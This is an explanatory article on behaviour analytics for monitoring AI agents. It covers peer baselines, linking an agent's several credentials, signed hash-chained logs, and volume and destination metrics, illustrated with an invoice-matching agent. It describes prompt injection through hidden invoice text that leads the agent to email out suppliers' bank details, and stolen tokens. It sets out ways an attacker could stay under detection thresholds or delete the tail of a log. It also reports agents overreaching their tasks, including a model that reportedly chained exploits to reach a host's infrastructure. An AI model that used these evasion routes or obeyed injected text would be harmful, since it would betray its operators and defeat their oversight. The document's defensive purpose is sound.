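# User and entity behaviour analytics for AI agents: peer baselines, drift detection and the cold-start problem

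## What behaviour analytics does, and why it is being applied to AI agents

User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) detects intrusion and misuse in computer systems. It learns from logs what each user account, machine or program normally does, and flags departures from that norm. Security teams first used it to find stolen accounts and dishonest employees. In both cases, the person logging in has a valid password. Since 2025 several security vendors have applied UEBA to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a database search or an email client. Agents also work with valid credentials, and they can do harm without breaking an access rule.

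### Rules and baselines

The older way to search logs is with a fixed rule. An analyst describes a pattern known to be bad, such as ten failed logins in a minute followed by a successful one, and the software raises an alert whenever the pattern occurs, regardless of who is involved. A baseline instead describes one entity's normal behaviour statistically over a stated period. An entity is whatever the system keeps a baseline for, such as a user, a credential, a server or an agent. A single threshold would not work for both a clerk who usually opens 40 customer records a day and a support manager who usually opens 900, because 600 records in a day is an anomaly for the clerk but fewer than usual for the manager.

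Rules and behavioural models also differ in their output. *Market Guide for User and Entity Behavior Analytics* (Sadowski, Litan and colleagues, 2018), written for the research firm Gartner, describes rules as deterministic, meaning that an alert follows whenever a rule triggers. A behavioural model estimates how abnormal an event is and how likely it is to be a threat, usually as a score from 0 to 100, and analysts can start with the highest scores. The guide recommends keeping both, because signatures and rules remain a cheap way to catch known attacks. It also warns that a model trained only on normal activity can detect abnormal events but cannot determine whether they are harmful, so a person has to interpret what it finds. If an employee was already stealing data when the profiling began, the theft becomes part of the baseline.

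The idea of behaviour analytics is much older than the name. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a consultancy's study for a client with mainframe computers, starts with the "masquerader", someone who has obtained another person's identifier and password. The computer can't tell this person from the legitimate user, but the masquerader's sessions add to the real user's own, so they should show up as use at odd hours, too many sessions, too much data or an unfamiliar choice of files. An employee who misuses their own access is harder to find, since there may be no extra sessions. According to the study, large transfers should stand out, but no satisfactory statistical method would detect someone who took two extra records. It still described audit logs as virtually the only way to detect actions that are "authorized but excessive".

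Lunt (1988), in *Automated Audit Trail Analysis and Intrusion Detection*, argued that no combination of technologies can stop legitimate users from abusing their authority, which leaves auditing as the last line of defence. The research institute SRI then built NIDES, a system that kept a statistical profile of each user and also ran rules to detect known kinds of intrusion. Commercial products still combine the two methods in this way.

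Gartner, which named the market, published its first guide to "user behavior analytics" in August 2014, according to Veriato's *The Rise of User Behavior Analytics*. IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* dates the addition of "entity" to 2015, when the method spread from people to servers, routers and connected devices. In 2018 Sadowski and colleagues expected UEBA to disappear as a separate product by 2021 and its techniques to appear in 80% of threat-detection products a year later. Much of UEBA did move into larger security suites, where most of the features for AI agents have appeared.

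A typical system compares a user's activity with three baselines, which Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)*, the documentation for its Sentinel product, lists as the user's own history, the behaviour of the user's peers, and the behaviour of the organisation as a whole. These comparisons work best together. One of Microsoft's examples is a search for failed sign-ins from a country where the user has never connected and from which the user's peers rarely connect. The first condition alone would catch every employee on a business trip to a new country, and the second removes most of those whose colleagues travel to the same place.

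### An agent that matches invoices

Suppose a company uses an agent to match suppliers' invoices to its purchase orders. When an invoice arrives in a shared mailbox, the agent reads it, looks up the order in the purchasing database, compares prices and quantities, and records a match in the accounting system. If the figures disagree, it emails the supplier with a question or passes the case to a clerk. The agent has permission to read every order and every supplier's record, including bank details, to write to the accounting system, and to send email outside the company.

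Each of these steps is a tool call. The language model produces a request that names a tool and its inputs, such as a database search for one order number. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next call. An agent's destinations are the resources and addresses that it reads from, writes to or sends data to, which here are the mailbox, the database, the accounting system and the supplier's address. The log of all this activity is the agent's telemetry.

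The company writes a single definition of the agent, which sets its model, instructions, tools and permissions. All agents built from that definition make up an agent type. The company may run two copies on a quiet day and thirty at the end of the month. Each copy is an agent instance, with its own identifier if the platform provides one. A run is one execution of a task from start to finish, here the handling of a single invoice. A workspace is the project, team or tenant in which an agent works and whose data it can reach. If the company has a German and a Spanish subsidiary with separate orders and suppliers, each subsidiary's agents have their own workspace. A baseline could be built for a type, an instance, a credential or a workspace, provided the logs record which one each action belongs to.

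### How a permitted agent goes wrong

Vendors offer behaviour analytics for agents as a way to reveal four situations in which every action can be within the agent's permissions.

The first is prompt injection, in which text placed in an agent's input or data makes it follow someone else's instructions. In *A new security baseline for enterprise agentic adoption*, a post for the software company Docker, Aleyner and Familusi (2026) give the example of a customer-support agent that receives a ticket with an attachment. The attachment contains a hidden instruction to query the customer database and send the results to an external address. In the accounts department, the invoice could contain white text on a white page telling the agent to collect all suppliers' bank details and email them to an address that resembles a supplier's. Nothing would block the agent, because it is allowed to read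 those records and send email.

An attacker who steals an agent's credential doesn't need to trick the model. An agent proves its identity with a token or key, and anyone who copies it can act as the agent from another machine. Such an attacker is a masquerader in the 1980 sense. In its documentation on risky agents, Microsoft treats an agent's failed attempt to reach a resource as a possible sign that an attacker is replaying its token where the token has no rights. A thief who stays within the token's rights causes no such failure, and can be detected only by which resources they use, how much they use them or when.

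Misconfiguration is a mistake and involves no attacker. An administrator can copy the Spanish agent's settings into the German workspace, for example, or grant access to one folder too many. Simon Hunt, chief product officer of the security vendor Securonix, describes an agent that updates a website and, because of one mistaken prompt and poor access rules, publishes whatever confidential material it can find.

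An agent can also exceed its task while trying to complete it. If the invoice agent can't find an order, it might search the contracts archive, then the clerks' correspondence, then another department's records, because its permissions allow it. Hunt writes that agents explore their "rights perimeter" much faster than a person could, and without a person's sense of what is appropriate. His example is an OpenAI model under test that reportedly chained together software vulnerabilities, gained privileges and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The example is imperfect because exploiting a vulnerability goes beyond anyone's permissions, and other security tools have a chance of catching it. Those tools have much less to detect when the invoice agent searches records it is permitted to read.

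A permission check establishes whether this identity may perform this action on this resource. It misses these cases because it normally takes no account of the 200 similar requests that came before, the task the agent was assigned, or whose instructions the model is following. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, Findlay Whitelaw of the security vendor Exabeam writes that a sequence of individually legitimate actions can produce a harmful result. The invoice agent's job includes reading a supplier's bank details and writing to an outside address. It does not include reading every supplier's bank details and then writing to a new address, but that pattern isn't visible in any single request.

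Granting an agent fewer permissions reduces the risk but can't remove it. JC's *Microsoft apresenta nova abordagem para proteger organizações contra riscos de agentes* (2026) reported that Microsoft has a feature that gives an agent only the privileges a particular task needs, for a limited time. Narrower permissions would stop the search through the contracts archive and make a stolen token less useful. But the invoice agent needs the purchasing database and an outgoing mailbox to do its work, and those are enough for the theft. Behaviour analytics covers part of the remaining risk. It still misses misuse that resembles normal activity, and an injected instruction that leaked one supplier's details a day to an address the agent already writes to would probably fall within the normal range.

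### Agents and people as subjects of a baseline

Agents lack much of what makes a person's account easy to profile. Employees keep roughly regular hours, connect from familiar places and use the applications their role requires. Whitelaw observes that activity at 3 a.m. may be a warning sign for an employee but means nothing for an agent that works around the clock. An agent may also contact dozens of services within seconds during one ordinary task, a rate that would look like an attack from a human account. A baseline built on human behaviour would therefore constantly flag agents that are working normally.

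People are less regular than this contrast suggests. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes a healthcare security leader who says authorised users may log in several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. The 2018 Gartner guide described profiling as not yet sufficiently proven for administrators, developers and knowledgeable insiders, because their work can be highly irregular.

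Unlike employees, many agents are copies of one another. Thirty instances of the invoice agent share the same model, instructions and tools, so they are far more alike than thirty people in one department, and comparing them can reveal smaller deviations. Agents can also be very short-lived. A software company's security chief told Pogorelec about AI activity that lasted just 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A team may see the network traffic from such activity and still struggle to tell which agent produced it. An instance that runs so briefly can't build up its own history, and UEBA systems commonly need a maturity period of days or weeks before they raise alerts based on an entity's own baseline.

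Writers disagree about whether agents are easier or harder to predict than people, and some articles give reasons for both views. Hunt describes an agent that summarises documents for one team and settles into a pattern of familiar repositories, known users and a predictable set of tools. Narrow work should produce a narrow baseline, and the invoice agent has perhaps four destinations where a clerk has forty. But Hunt also writes that an agent's behaviour can change with its context, its instructions and the systems it meets. Because the model chooses the steps, an agent may do things that nobody specified and open a system that the person who assigned the task never uses, and this can be a sensible way to finish the job.

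These claims are partly about different things. An agent's definition sets which tools it has and its permissions limit what it can reach, so its range of possible behaviour is fairly stable until someone changes either. What it does within that range varies with the input. A clean invoice might take six tool calls and a disputed one forty, with no change in the agent. A baseline of what an agent reaches should therefore stay reliable for longer than a baseline of step counts or sequences, and an agent with one task should be easier to profile than a general assistant that will try whatever an employee types. A general assistant has more in common with the administrators and developers whom the older systems struggled to profile. Hunt and Whitelaw both work for companies that sell behaviour analytics, and neither gives measurements. Security staff are divided on whether they can establish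 what is normal for an agent.

### The first products

Exabeam announced in September 2025 that its platform would collect telemetry from Google's Agentspace, a product for running agents in a company, and from Model Armor, Google's filter for model inputs and outputs. Exabeam (2025) presented agents as a new class of insider, "malfunctioning, misaligned, or outright subverted" rather than malicious, negligent or compromised like human insiders. In January 2026 the company added a joint timeline for investigations and a view of how much agent activity an organisation monitors. Its product chief claimed that Exabeam was "the first to apply UEBA to AI agents", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Exabeam helps teams assess their security posture around AI usage*. In April 2026 it extended the monitoring to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, according to SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam expands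 Agent Behavior Analytics to secure AI agents* (2026).

Microsoft approached behaviour analytics for agents through its identity systems. On 18 November 2025 it announced Agent 365, a platform for registering and controlling a company's agents that can cut off an agent's access based on its behaviour and risk level, as @IT's *MSがAIによるセキュリティ運用自動化を拡充、Microsoft 365 E5利用者には無料枠付与(制限あり)* (2025) reported. Its Entra ID Protection service determines a baseline for an agent's normal activity and flags activity such as access to unfamiliar resources and a sudden rise in sign-ins. Microsoft has labelled these detections a preview. In October 2026 it announced continuous risk assessment that can limit an agent's access, require human approval or stop the agent.

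Two more vendors followed in the summer of 2026. On 28 July, Abnormal AI (2026), known for email security, announced a product that sets a baseline for each AI tool and agent and flags, for example, an agent that suddenly gains access far beyond its role. In September it put a version for cloud systems into private preview (Lagonsin, 2026, *Abnormal AI launches cloud security for rogue agents*). Securonix announced its agent monitoring in early August, with support for Anthropic's Claude, Gemini, Copilot and GitHub Copilot (Lagonsin, 2026, *Securonix expands SIEM with Sentinel & AI risk tools*). Hunt calls the method "agent and entity behaviour analytics" (AEBA), but describes it as an extension of the principles behind UEBA.

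There are already many agents that such products might have to watch. Microsoft reported more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 in November 2026, according to Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026). The figure is the company's own count and does not show how many of those agents have a working baseline.

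## Recording what an agent did and deciding which entity did it

Before an analytics system can learn what the invoice agent normally does, it has to identify which log records came from that agent. Most business software logs the credential it received rather than the agent that used it, and an agent may use several credentials in one run.

### One run across several logs

Most runs of the invoice agent start when an invoice arrives, but a clerk can also start one by hand. Suppose a clerk called Marta asks the agent in a chat window to match an invoice. The agent looks up the order, finds that the supplier has billed for two boxes too many, records the mismatch in the accounting system and emails the supplier. An investigator would want to trace this run from Marta to the agent, then to its tools and the systems they act on, but each step leaves its record in a different place.

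| Step | Where the record is | Identity in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Marta asks the agent to match the invoice | Agent platform's log | Marta's account and a conversation identifier |
| The agent obtains an access token | Identity provider's sign-in log | The account or agent identity that received the token |
| The model requests an order lookup | Agent platform's log, if developers have set it up | The agent's name or identifier |
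| The database returns the order | Database log | svc-agent-bot |
| The accounting system stores the mismatch | API gateway or application log | API_KEY_12345 |
| The mail server sends the question | Mail log | agent.service@company.com |

The last three identities come from Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a July 2026 white paper. In Exabeam's example, the API key appears in calls to GitHub, a code-hosting service, instead of to an accounting system.

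Marta's account appears only at the start, and nothing in the database log connects svc-agent-bot with the API key. Some platforms attach a session, conversation or request identifier to each tool call. If the database and mail server keep that identifier, an analyst can use it to join the records. Otherwise, according to Exabeam, analysts have to compare timestamps, tool calls and patterns of API use by hand and infer that an agent was involved. This may work on a quiet day, but at the end of the month, when thirty copies of the agent are matching invoices, several database queries may fall in the same second as the suspicious email, and timestamps alone can't show which copy sent it.

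### Three identities for one agent

A UEBA system that treats each credential as a separate entity would build three baselines for the invoice agent. Suppose each credential normally accounts for 100 actions a day, with a standard deviation of 20, and the system raises an alert at three standard deviations above the mean, or 160 actions. One day, an injected instruction raises each credential's count to 140. Each count is two standard deviations above its mean, so the system raises no alert.

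Over the same day, the agent's total rose from 300 actions to 420. If the three counts vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of √3 × 20, or about 35. The rise of 120 is about 3.5 standard deviations, so a baseline for the whole agent would have raised an alert.

Combining the counts helps less when they rise and fall together. If an agent has k credentials with equally variable counts, each z standard deviations above normal, and the correlation between any two counts is ρ, the total is z × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)) standard deviations above normal. With a correlation of 0.5, the total in this example is 2.4 standard deviations above normal, below the threshold. The invoice agent's counts are probably correlated, because a busy day brings more lookups, accounting entries and emails.

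Linking the credentials also lets a system connect events regardless of their volume, such as reads of bank details in the database log and an email to a new address in the mail log. In a similar example from Exabeam, an attacker steals a code-review agent's credentials and approves a malicious change. A system with linked records could detect that no code analysis came before the approval. Exabeam says it is still building this detection, because the agent's credentials currently appear in logs as separate identities.

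Shared credentials cause the opposite problem. If the invoice agent and a reporting agent both log in to the database as svc-agent-bot, their activity goes into one baseline. The reporting agent reads thousands of records every night, so a bulk read by the invoice agent would look normal.

### Choosing the level of a baseline

A credential is the easiest entity to keep a baseline for, since nearly every log contains one. The baseline can reveal a stolen key when someone starts using it from an unfamiliar address or at an unusual rate. But it can't separate agents that share a key, and it splits the activity of an agent with several keys across several baselines.

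A baseline for each agent instance can show that one copy of the invoice agent is behaving differently while the others work as usual. But a copy that runs for two days at the end of the month has very little history. A baseline for the agent type builds up much faster because every run of every copy contributes to it. It also helps detect changes that affect all copies, such as a new model or edited instructions.

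But a type's total can hide a single compromised copy. If thirty copies each read 200 records a day, the total is 6,000, and a copy that doubles its reading raises it by only about 3%. If an attacker instead made every copy read five extra records a day, the change would be hard to notice in any one copy's baseline, because a copy's daily count might ordinarily be 190 or 215. It would be somewhat easier to notice in the total, which varies less in proportion if the copies' workloads are independent.

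A workspace baseline describes how all the agents in one project or subsidiary use its data. If an administrator mistakenly gives the Spanish subsidiary's agent access to the German workspace, this baseline can show that an unfamiliar agent is reading German orders. But a rise in the workspace's total volume doesn't show which agent caused it.

A baseline for the user who starts the runs can also be useful, especially with a general chat assistant. It could reveal an employee who suddenly uses the assistant to search files unrelated to their job. It doesn't help with runs that start automatically, and if the agent uses the user's own account, the system may confuse the user's actions with those the agent took for them.

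A company can keep baselines at several levels, because the same database query can count towards the baselines for a credential, an agent instance, an agent type, a workspace and a user. The query's record must contain all five identifiers, or another log must supply the missing ones.

### Blueprints and identities in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID supplies some of these identifiers. It gives agents their own kind of identity in a company's directory, and became generally available in April 2026, according to Devicebase's *General Availability* (2026). Its two main objects are the blueprint and the agent identity. A blueprint is a template for deploying "multiple agents of the same type", in the words of Microsoft's documentation. An agent identity represents an agent made from that template.

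The blueprint holds the credentials, while the agent identity holds the permissions (Compass Security, 2026). When the invoice agent needs access to a resource, it uses the blueprint's credentials to obtain a token for its own agent identity. In the audit log, the agentType field distinguishes agents from ordinary applications and users, and the blueprintId field lets an analyst find every identity created from the same blueprint.

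Blueprints and agent identities don't correspond exactly to agent types and instances. In its planning guide, Microsoft recommends one blueprint per trust boundary, meaning a group of agents that share a runtime, secrets, a file system and a network. The invoice agent and an agent that sends payment reminders could therefore share a blueprint, even though they have different instructions and tools. Microsoft also recommends one identity per "logical agent" and advises that extra copies of the same code don't need their own. All thirty copies of the invoice agent would therefore appear under one identity.

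Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether an agent identity represents a running instance or a type of agent. Microsoft recommends "a unique identity per agent instance" on its best-practices page, and defines an agent identity as a specific running instance in its guide to Microsoft Entra's logs. But a company that follows the planning guide will get identities that are closer to types, and will need a session identifier or the host machine's name to tell the copies apart. Developers can also create an identity at the start of a task and delete it at the end, in which case the identity would correspond to a single run.

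When an agent works in the background, the token's subject is the agent identity. When it acts for a signed-in user, the subject is the user and the agent appears as the actor. A monitoring rule that checks only the subject would miss the agent in every run of this second kind. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that older rules may also miss agents altogether because they don't recognise the new agentType values.

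Grouping identities by blueprint also helps with security. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) warns that anyone with permission to add credentials to a blueprint can take over all the agent identities made from it, including those in other organisations. An intruder could spread their activity across these identities so that each one's behaviour changes only slightly. Datadog recommends an alert whenever someone adds a credential to a blueprint, which could reveal the takeover before the agents' behaviour changes.

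### Exabeam's three tiers

Many agents don't have an Entra identity, so products have to work with whatever logs exist. Exabeam divides agents into three tiers by how closely a company has integrated them with its systems, and it models a different entity in each tier.

| Tier | Examples | Entity that Exabeam models | Gaps it acknowledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise chatbots | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot | The user's behaviour when using the chatbot | Some Gemini logs lack the user's identity, and Copilot's own activity is only partly visible |
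| Semi-autonomous agents | Claude Code, custom agents | The agent's behaviour across several credentials | The credentials can't be linked reliably, and custom agents often lack standard logs |
| Digital workers | OpenClaw, Devin | The agent as a user in the company's directory | The agent needs a maturity period, and using other credentials can break the link |

The invoice agent is semi-autonomous, the category with the most serious gaps. Exabeam is developing software libraries that would tag each operation with an agent identifier. It acknowledges that tagging would not fully unify the credentials, and says that linking them is under active research and development. Self-hosted models often produce little telemetry of their own, and an agent on an isolated network may produce no records that Exabeam can collect.

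Exabeam claims "complete coverage" for digital workers, but says that attribution depends on the agent using its credentials consistently. If a digital worker has a directory account and a separate API key for the accounting system, its activity could again appear under two entities.

Exabeam recommends registering agents as users wherever possible, because existing UEBA models can then track them without modification. Microsoft, however, recommends against giving agents regular user accounts. Its detection models are tuned to the way people sign in, so mixing agents into the same accounts makes detection worse for both people and agents. Controls such as multifactor authentication can also fail for agents, and a process for removing former employees might remove an agent's access by mistake.

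The two companies agree that an agent should have a consistent identity. Microsoft mainly objects to accounts that look like a person's, and a separate identity type avoids that problem where the company's other systems support it. Some systems still require a user account. If the invoice agent needs its own Exchange mailbox, Microsoft provides an "agent's user account", which Entra pairs with exactly one agent identity. The agent then has two identities in the logs, but the directory records the connection between them.

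### A proposal for signed records

All of these methods rely on the logs being genuine. An intruder who can add or delete records could hide an agent's actions or corrupt its baseline. In *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, Sharif (2026) proposes a common record format that would make such tampering easier to detect. Hunt uses the same abbreviation for a separate Securonix method.

Sharif's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is an individual submission that the IETF has not adopted as a standard. Version 01 is dated 26 August 2026 and expires on 27 February 2027. The draft also proposes ways to exchange baselines, attest peer groups and score deviations, and illustrates them with a hypothetical attack instead of deployment results.

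Each record describes one action. It contains identifiers for the event, the agent and the host runtime, which is the environment where the agent runs, along with the time, the type of event and details of the action. In the draft's example, a payment agent calls a payment tool, and the record includes the recipient, the amount, the duration of 142 milliseconds and the outcome "allowed". Three other elements help to reveal tampering:

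- **Sequence number.** Each agent numbers its events in order.
- **Hash link.** A hash is a short digital fingerprint of some data, which changes if anyone changes the data. Each record contains the SHA-256 hash of the agent's previous record, so the records form a chain. The first record has 64 zeros in place of a hash.
- **Signature.** The agent or its host signs each record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since.

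Suppose record 502 shows the invoice agent emailing bank details to an attacker. If the attacker deletes that record from the log, the numbers jump from 501 to 503, and the hash in record 503 no longer matches the record before it. Changing the recipient in record 502 would invalidate its signature and cause the same hash mismatch. The attacker can't renumber record 503 or forge a replacement for 502 without a valid signing key.

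Sharif also addresses attackers who resend copies of genuine records. The collection system rejects duplicates and records from the wrong host. The analysis system rejects records with timestamps more than about five minutes from the current time, unless an operator has explicitly arranged to import older ones.

The chain is less useful if records are missing from the end. An attacker who deletes record 502 and everything after it leaves a valid chain that ends at 501. The system can detect the gap when a later record arrives, but until then the agent may seem idle. An attacker who controls the host might also stop the host from creating a record, so that no number is missing. If the host holds the signing key, the attacker could sign false records too. Comparing the chain with the mail server's log could reveal the email missing from the chain, provided the attacker hasn't changed that log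 too.

Signatures also don't show whether an action was legitimate. If a prompt injection makes the invoice agent email an attacker, the host will create a correctly signed record of that email. The draft relies on behavioural baselines and detection rules to find hijacked agents, and on baselines to find attackers who have stolen a signing key.

If thirty copies of an agent share an identifier, they have to coordinate a single sequence of record numbers, or several will each produce a record numbered 502. Giving each copy its own identifier solves this, but it differs from Microsoft's advice to let copies share one, and an analyst would then need another field to group the copies by type.

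### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting monitoring data, offers a more widely used format. It records each operation as a span, which has a start and an end. Spans can contain other spans, so the span for the invoice agent's run can contain one for each tool call. According to the monitoring company Honeycomb, the coding agent Claude Code can send OpenTelemetry data that includes the conversation identifier, the model and the name of the tool.

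OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines standard operations for creating an agent, invoking it and executing a tool. An invocation span can include the agent's identifier, name and version, a conversation identifier, the model, and the numbers of input and output tokens. The name and version could identify the invoice agent's type, as long as its developers change the version whenever they change its instructions or tools. The conventions don't specify whether the agent identifier should refer to a definition or a running copy, so two platforms could use it differently.

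The conventions require the identifier, name and version only when they apply or are available. A record can therefore follow the conventions without showing which agent produced it. The conventions also don't provide the hash links and signatures in Sharif's draft, so a company that needs protection against tampering has to add it elsewhere.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. Wang (2026) reports that OpenTelemetry moved them into a separate repository in June 2026, and that this repository had no official release as of 21 August. The repository labels the conventions "Development". Renaming a field could disrupt a baseline, because token use might appear to fall to zero if the system still reads the old field.

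### Sub-agents and short-lived agents

Attribution becomes harder when one agent starts another. If the invoice agent can't find an order, it might create a sub-agent to search the contracts archive. The archive's log may then show 400 reads by an identity that didn't exist a minute earlier. The investigator needs to know which agent created the sub-agent, which run it belonged to and who started that run.

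Sharif's draft requires a signed record whenever an agent delegates work. The parent agent signs for the sub-agent, whose permissions must not exceed the parent's. If the invoice agent has no access to the contracts archive, there should be an alert when one of its sub-agents gains access. The draft also requires support for rules that detect long delegation chains and unusually rapid creation of sub-agents.

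Checking permissions won't catch a sub-agent that stays within them. If twenty sub-agents each read ten suppliers' bank details, only the total for the original run would show that the task involved 200 suppliers. Nested spans in OpenTelemetry could support this count if the software keeps the link each time one agent starts another. Exabeam is exploring a graph of relationships such as "User A created Agent X", which would help an investigator find the person behind an agent.

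The 30-second agent in Pogorelec's article, a security chief's illustration rather than a reported attack, shows what happens when these connections are missing. The virtual machine's address in a network log doesn't identify the program that used it, and the agent may have been several layers deep inside another process. If the company deletes the machine and its local logs, there may be nothing left to connect the traffic with an agent. To prevent this, the company has to record the agent's identifier and its parent when the agent starts, and send the logs to another machine before deleting the virtual machine.

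### The privacy cost of logging prompts

Most of the records described so far are metadata, such as the time of a tool call, the database it queried and the number of tokens used. A company can also log the content of prompts, documents and tool results. Metadata could show that the hijacked invoice agent read many suppliers' records and then emailed a new address. The content would also include the hidden text in the invoice that made the agent do this, which could save an investigator a lot of time.

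That content may include suppliers' bank details, employees' names and whatever people type into a chat window. If a company logs all of it, security analysts may gain access to information they couldn't open in the original systems, and an intruder has another place to steal it from. OpenTelemetry makes recording system instructions and chat messages opt-in. Exabeam's planned libraries would collect prompts and reasoning steps as well as tool calls, to show how an agent reached its decisions.

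Sharif's draft requires companies to encrypt stored records, limit how long they keep them, and include as little personal information as possible. It recommends replacing names with substitute identifiers, such as hashes or tokens, when an analyst only needs to connect related records. A baseline can count how many suppliers an agent looked up without containing their names. A plain hash of a bank account number offers limited protection, because someone could hash every plausible number until one matches. It is safer to use random tokens and keep the real numbers in a separate, protected table.

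A right to erasure under privacy law can also conflict with the hash chain, because changing an old record breaks its link to the next one. The draft accepts that erasure may cause some loss of integrity. A company can reduce this problem by using random tokens in the records from the start and keeping the identities they stand for in a separate table. It can then delete a person's entry from the table without changing the signed record.

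## Building a baseline of resource use, volume and destinations

Once a system can tell which records belong to the invoice agent, it can work out what the agent normally does. Suppose the agent has handled about 200 invoices a day for six months, and nobody has changed its model, instructions or tools in that time. This is the easy case because the agent has plenty of history. Its baseline could cover the resources each run uses, the volume of data it handles and the destinations it contacts.

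### Resource use

Tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), computing time, cost and run time all measure how much work a run took. If hidden text in an invoice makes the agent search every supplier's record, all four will probably rise. A thief who copies the key that the agent uses to access the language model, and runs their own prompts with it, will add costs that don't match any invoice the agent processed. But harmless events can also change these numbers. A slow database makes runs longer, a forty-page invoice takes more tokens, and an administrator who switches to another model can change the cost of every run.

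Token counts also grow faster than the number of steps, because many agents resend the whole conversation to the model at every step. If each step adds about the same amount of text, the model processes n(n + 1)/2 times that amount over a run of n steps. That is 21 times the amount for a clean invoice with six steps and 820 times for a disputed one with forty, so the disputed invoice uses about 39 times as many input tokens for about seven times as many steps.

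Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured how much token use varies in ordinary work. They ran coding agents built on eight models four times each on 500 software problems. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same problem. An alert at twice the usual token count would therefore flag many ordinary runs of a coding agent. The invoice agent has a narrower task, so its token use may vary less.

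Token use also depends on the model. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. Human experts' ratings of a problem's difficulty predicted token use only weakly. The models' own forecasts did little better, with correlations of at most 0.39, and were systematically too low. Past runs of the same task are more useful. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a single trial run of a coding task predicted the cost of differently worded versions with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without a trial. Most invoices arrive only once, but if an agent repeats a job every night, it makes sense to compare that job with its own earlier runs instead of with everything the agent does.

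Bai and colleagues also found that the expensive runs contained more repeated views and edits of the same files. This suggests that counting distinct records as well as tokens could distinguish a stuck agent from a hijacked one, although the study included no attacks. A stuck invoice agent would reread the same few records, while a hijacked one collecting bank details would read many different ones.

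### Volume

Volume can mean the number of tool calls, records read or bytes sent, and each can reveal a different theft. If one supplier's bank details take up 100 bytes, the details of 5,000 suppliers come to half a megabyte, which is less than many scanned invoices. A baseline of bytes sent would miss this theft, but a baseline of records read would show 5,000 records in a run that normally needs ten. A leak of twenty scanned contracts would instead stand out in bytes sent, because twenty records is fairly close to normal.

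Neither measurement shows how sensitive the data is. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* suggests adding Amazon Macie, which looks for unusual amounts of personal data and credentials in the stored files an agent opens.

Volume also rises for ordinary reasons. The agent may have to work through a backlog after an outage, a large supplier may start sending scans instead of text files, or an auditor might ask for a second check of last year's invoices.

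Microsoft Sentinel has a detection for unusual transfers from S3, Amazon's file storage. Microsoft says it compares the volume and frequency of transfers and the number of files with baselines for each user, service and resource. The description mentions unusually large retrievals, but the operations listed beneath it are uploads, copies and batch jobs. The list omits GetObject, the ordinary download operation, although Microsoft's blog post on the same detection uses it as its example. A company that wants to catch bulk downloads should test the detection before relying on it.

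### Destinations

New destinations can reveal misuse that doesn't show up in volume. In the bank-details attack, the email could be a normal size but go to an address the agent has never used. Harmless changes also create new destinations, for example when the company signs up a supplier, a supplier changes its domain or a database migration renames tables.

The level of detail recorded about destinations affects what a system can find. If it records IP addresses, it may flag a familiar service whenever the provider moves it to another server. If it records only domains, it will treat a file-sharing site as one destination, whether the files go to a supplier's account there or an attacker's.

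A system can score a destination by estimating its probability from past use. If the agent has made N contacts with K different destinations, and c of them were with destination d, a smoothed estimate is:

p(d) = (c + α) / (N + α(K + 1))

The constant α is a small positive number, often 1. It gives a destination with no past contacts a small probability instead of zero. The extra 1 next to K reserves a share of the probability for all unseen destinations combined. The score is −log₂ p(d), so rarer destinations score higher.

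Suppose the agent has sent 2,000 emails to 150 addresses, and α is 1. A supplier that received 40 of them has a probability of 41/2,151, or 1.9%, and a score of 5.7. A new address has a probability of 1/2,151, or about 0.05%, and a score of 11.1.

This probably exaggerates how unusual a new address is. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance of an unseen destination from the number of destinations that have appeared exactly once. If 20 of the 150 addresses received a single email, the estimate is 20/2,000, or 1%, about twenty times higher. This agent routinely deals with new suppliers, but if it has read the same four database tables for six months, a fifth table is a much stronger sign of trouble than a new address. A system should therefore keep separate baselines for email addresses and tables. It could also check each new address against the company's register of suppliers, which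 would identify most of the harmless ones.

Microsoft offers a detection for connections to untrusted public networks at regular intervals, a pattern typical of malware that contacts its operator. An agent that checks a supplier's website every five minutes could produce the same pattern. In March 2026, Microsoft withdrew two detections for domain names that looked computer-generated because of the "low quality of results".

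### Counting per invoice

On an ordinary day, the agent reads about 2,000 records to match 200 invoices. At the end of the month, it might read 15,000 records in a day to match 1,500 invoices. Compared with a baseline of daily totals, that is a large rise, although the agent still reads ten records per invoice. Daily totals can also hide an attack. If a hijacked run reads 500 records on an ordinary day, fifty times as many as a run usually reads, the total rises by only about a quarter, which could look like a busy day.

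A longer history doesn't always solve the month-end problem. According to AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*, CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service, learns hourly, daily and weekly patterns from up to two weeks of data but can't capture one-time events such as Black Friday. Two weeks is also too short to learn a monthly cycle, but the number of records per invoice should stay much the same throughout the month.

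Tool calls would be a poor unit of work, because a hijacked agent that makes fifty times as many calls of normal size would still average a normal number of bytes per call. The number of invoices received is a better unit, because the agent doesn't control it. Dividing by the number of invoice lines would make long and short invoices easier to compare, but the sender controls that number, so an attacker could send a 300-line invoice to make 300 lookups look proportionate.

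Totals are still worth keeping because an attacker with a stolen credential might start hundreds of extra runs, each of normal size, or query the database without starting a run at all. If the logs are complete, a query that belongs to no run is suspicious in itself.

### Choosing metrics for an agent

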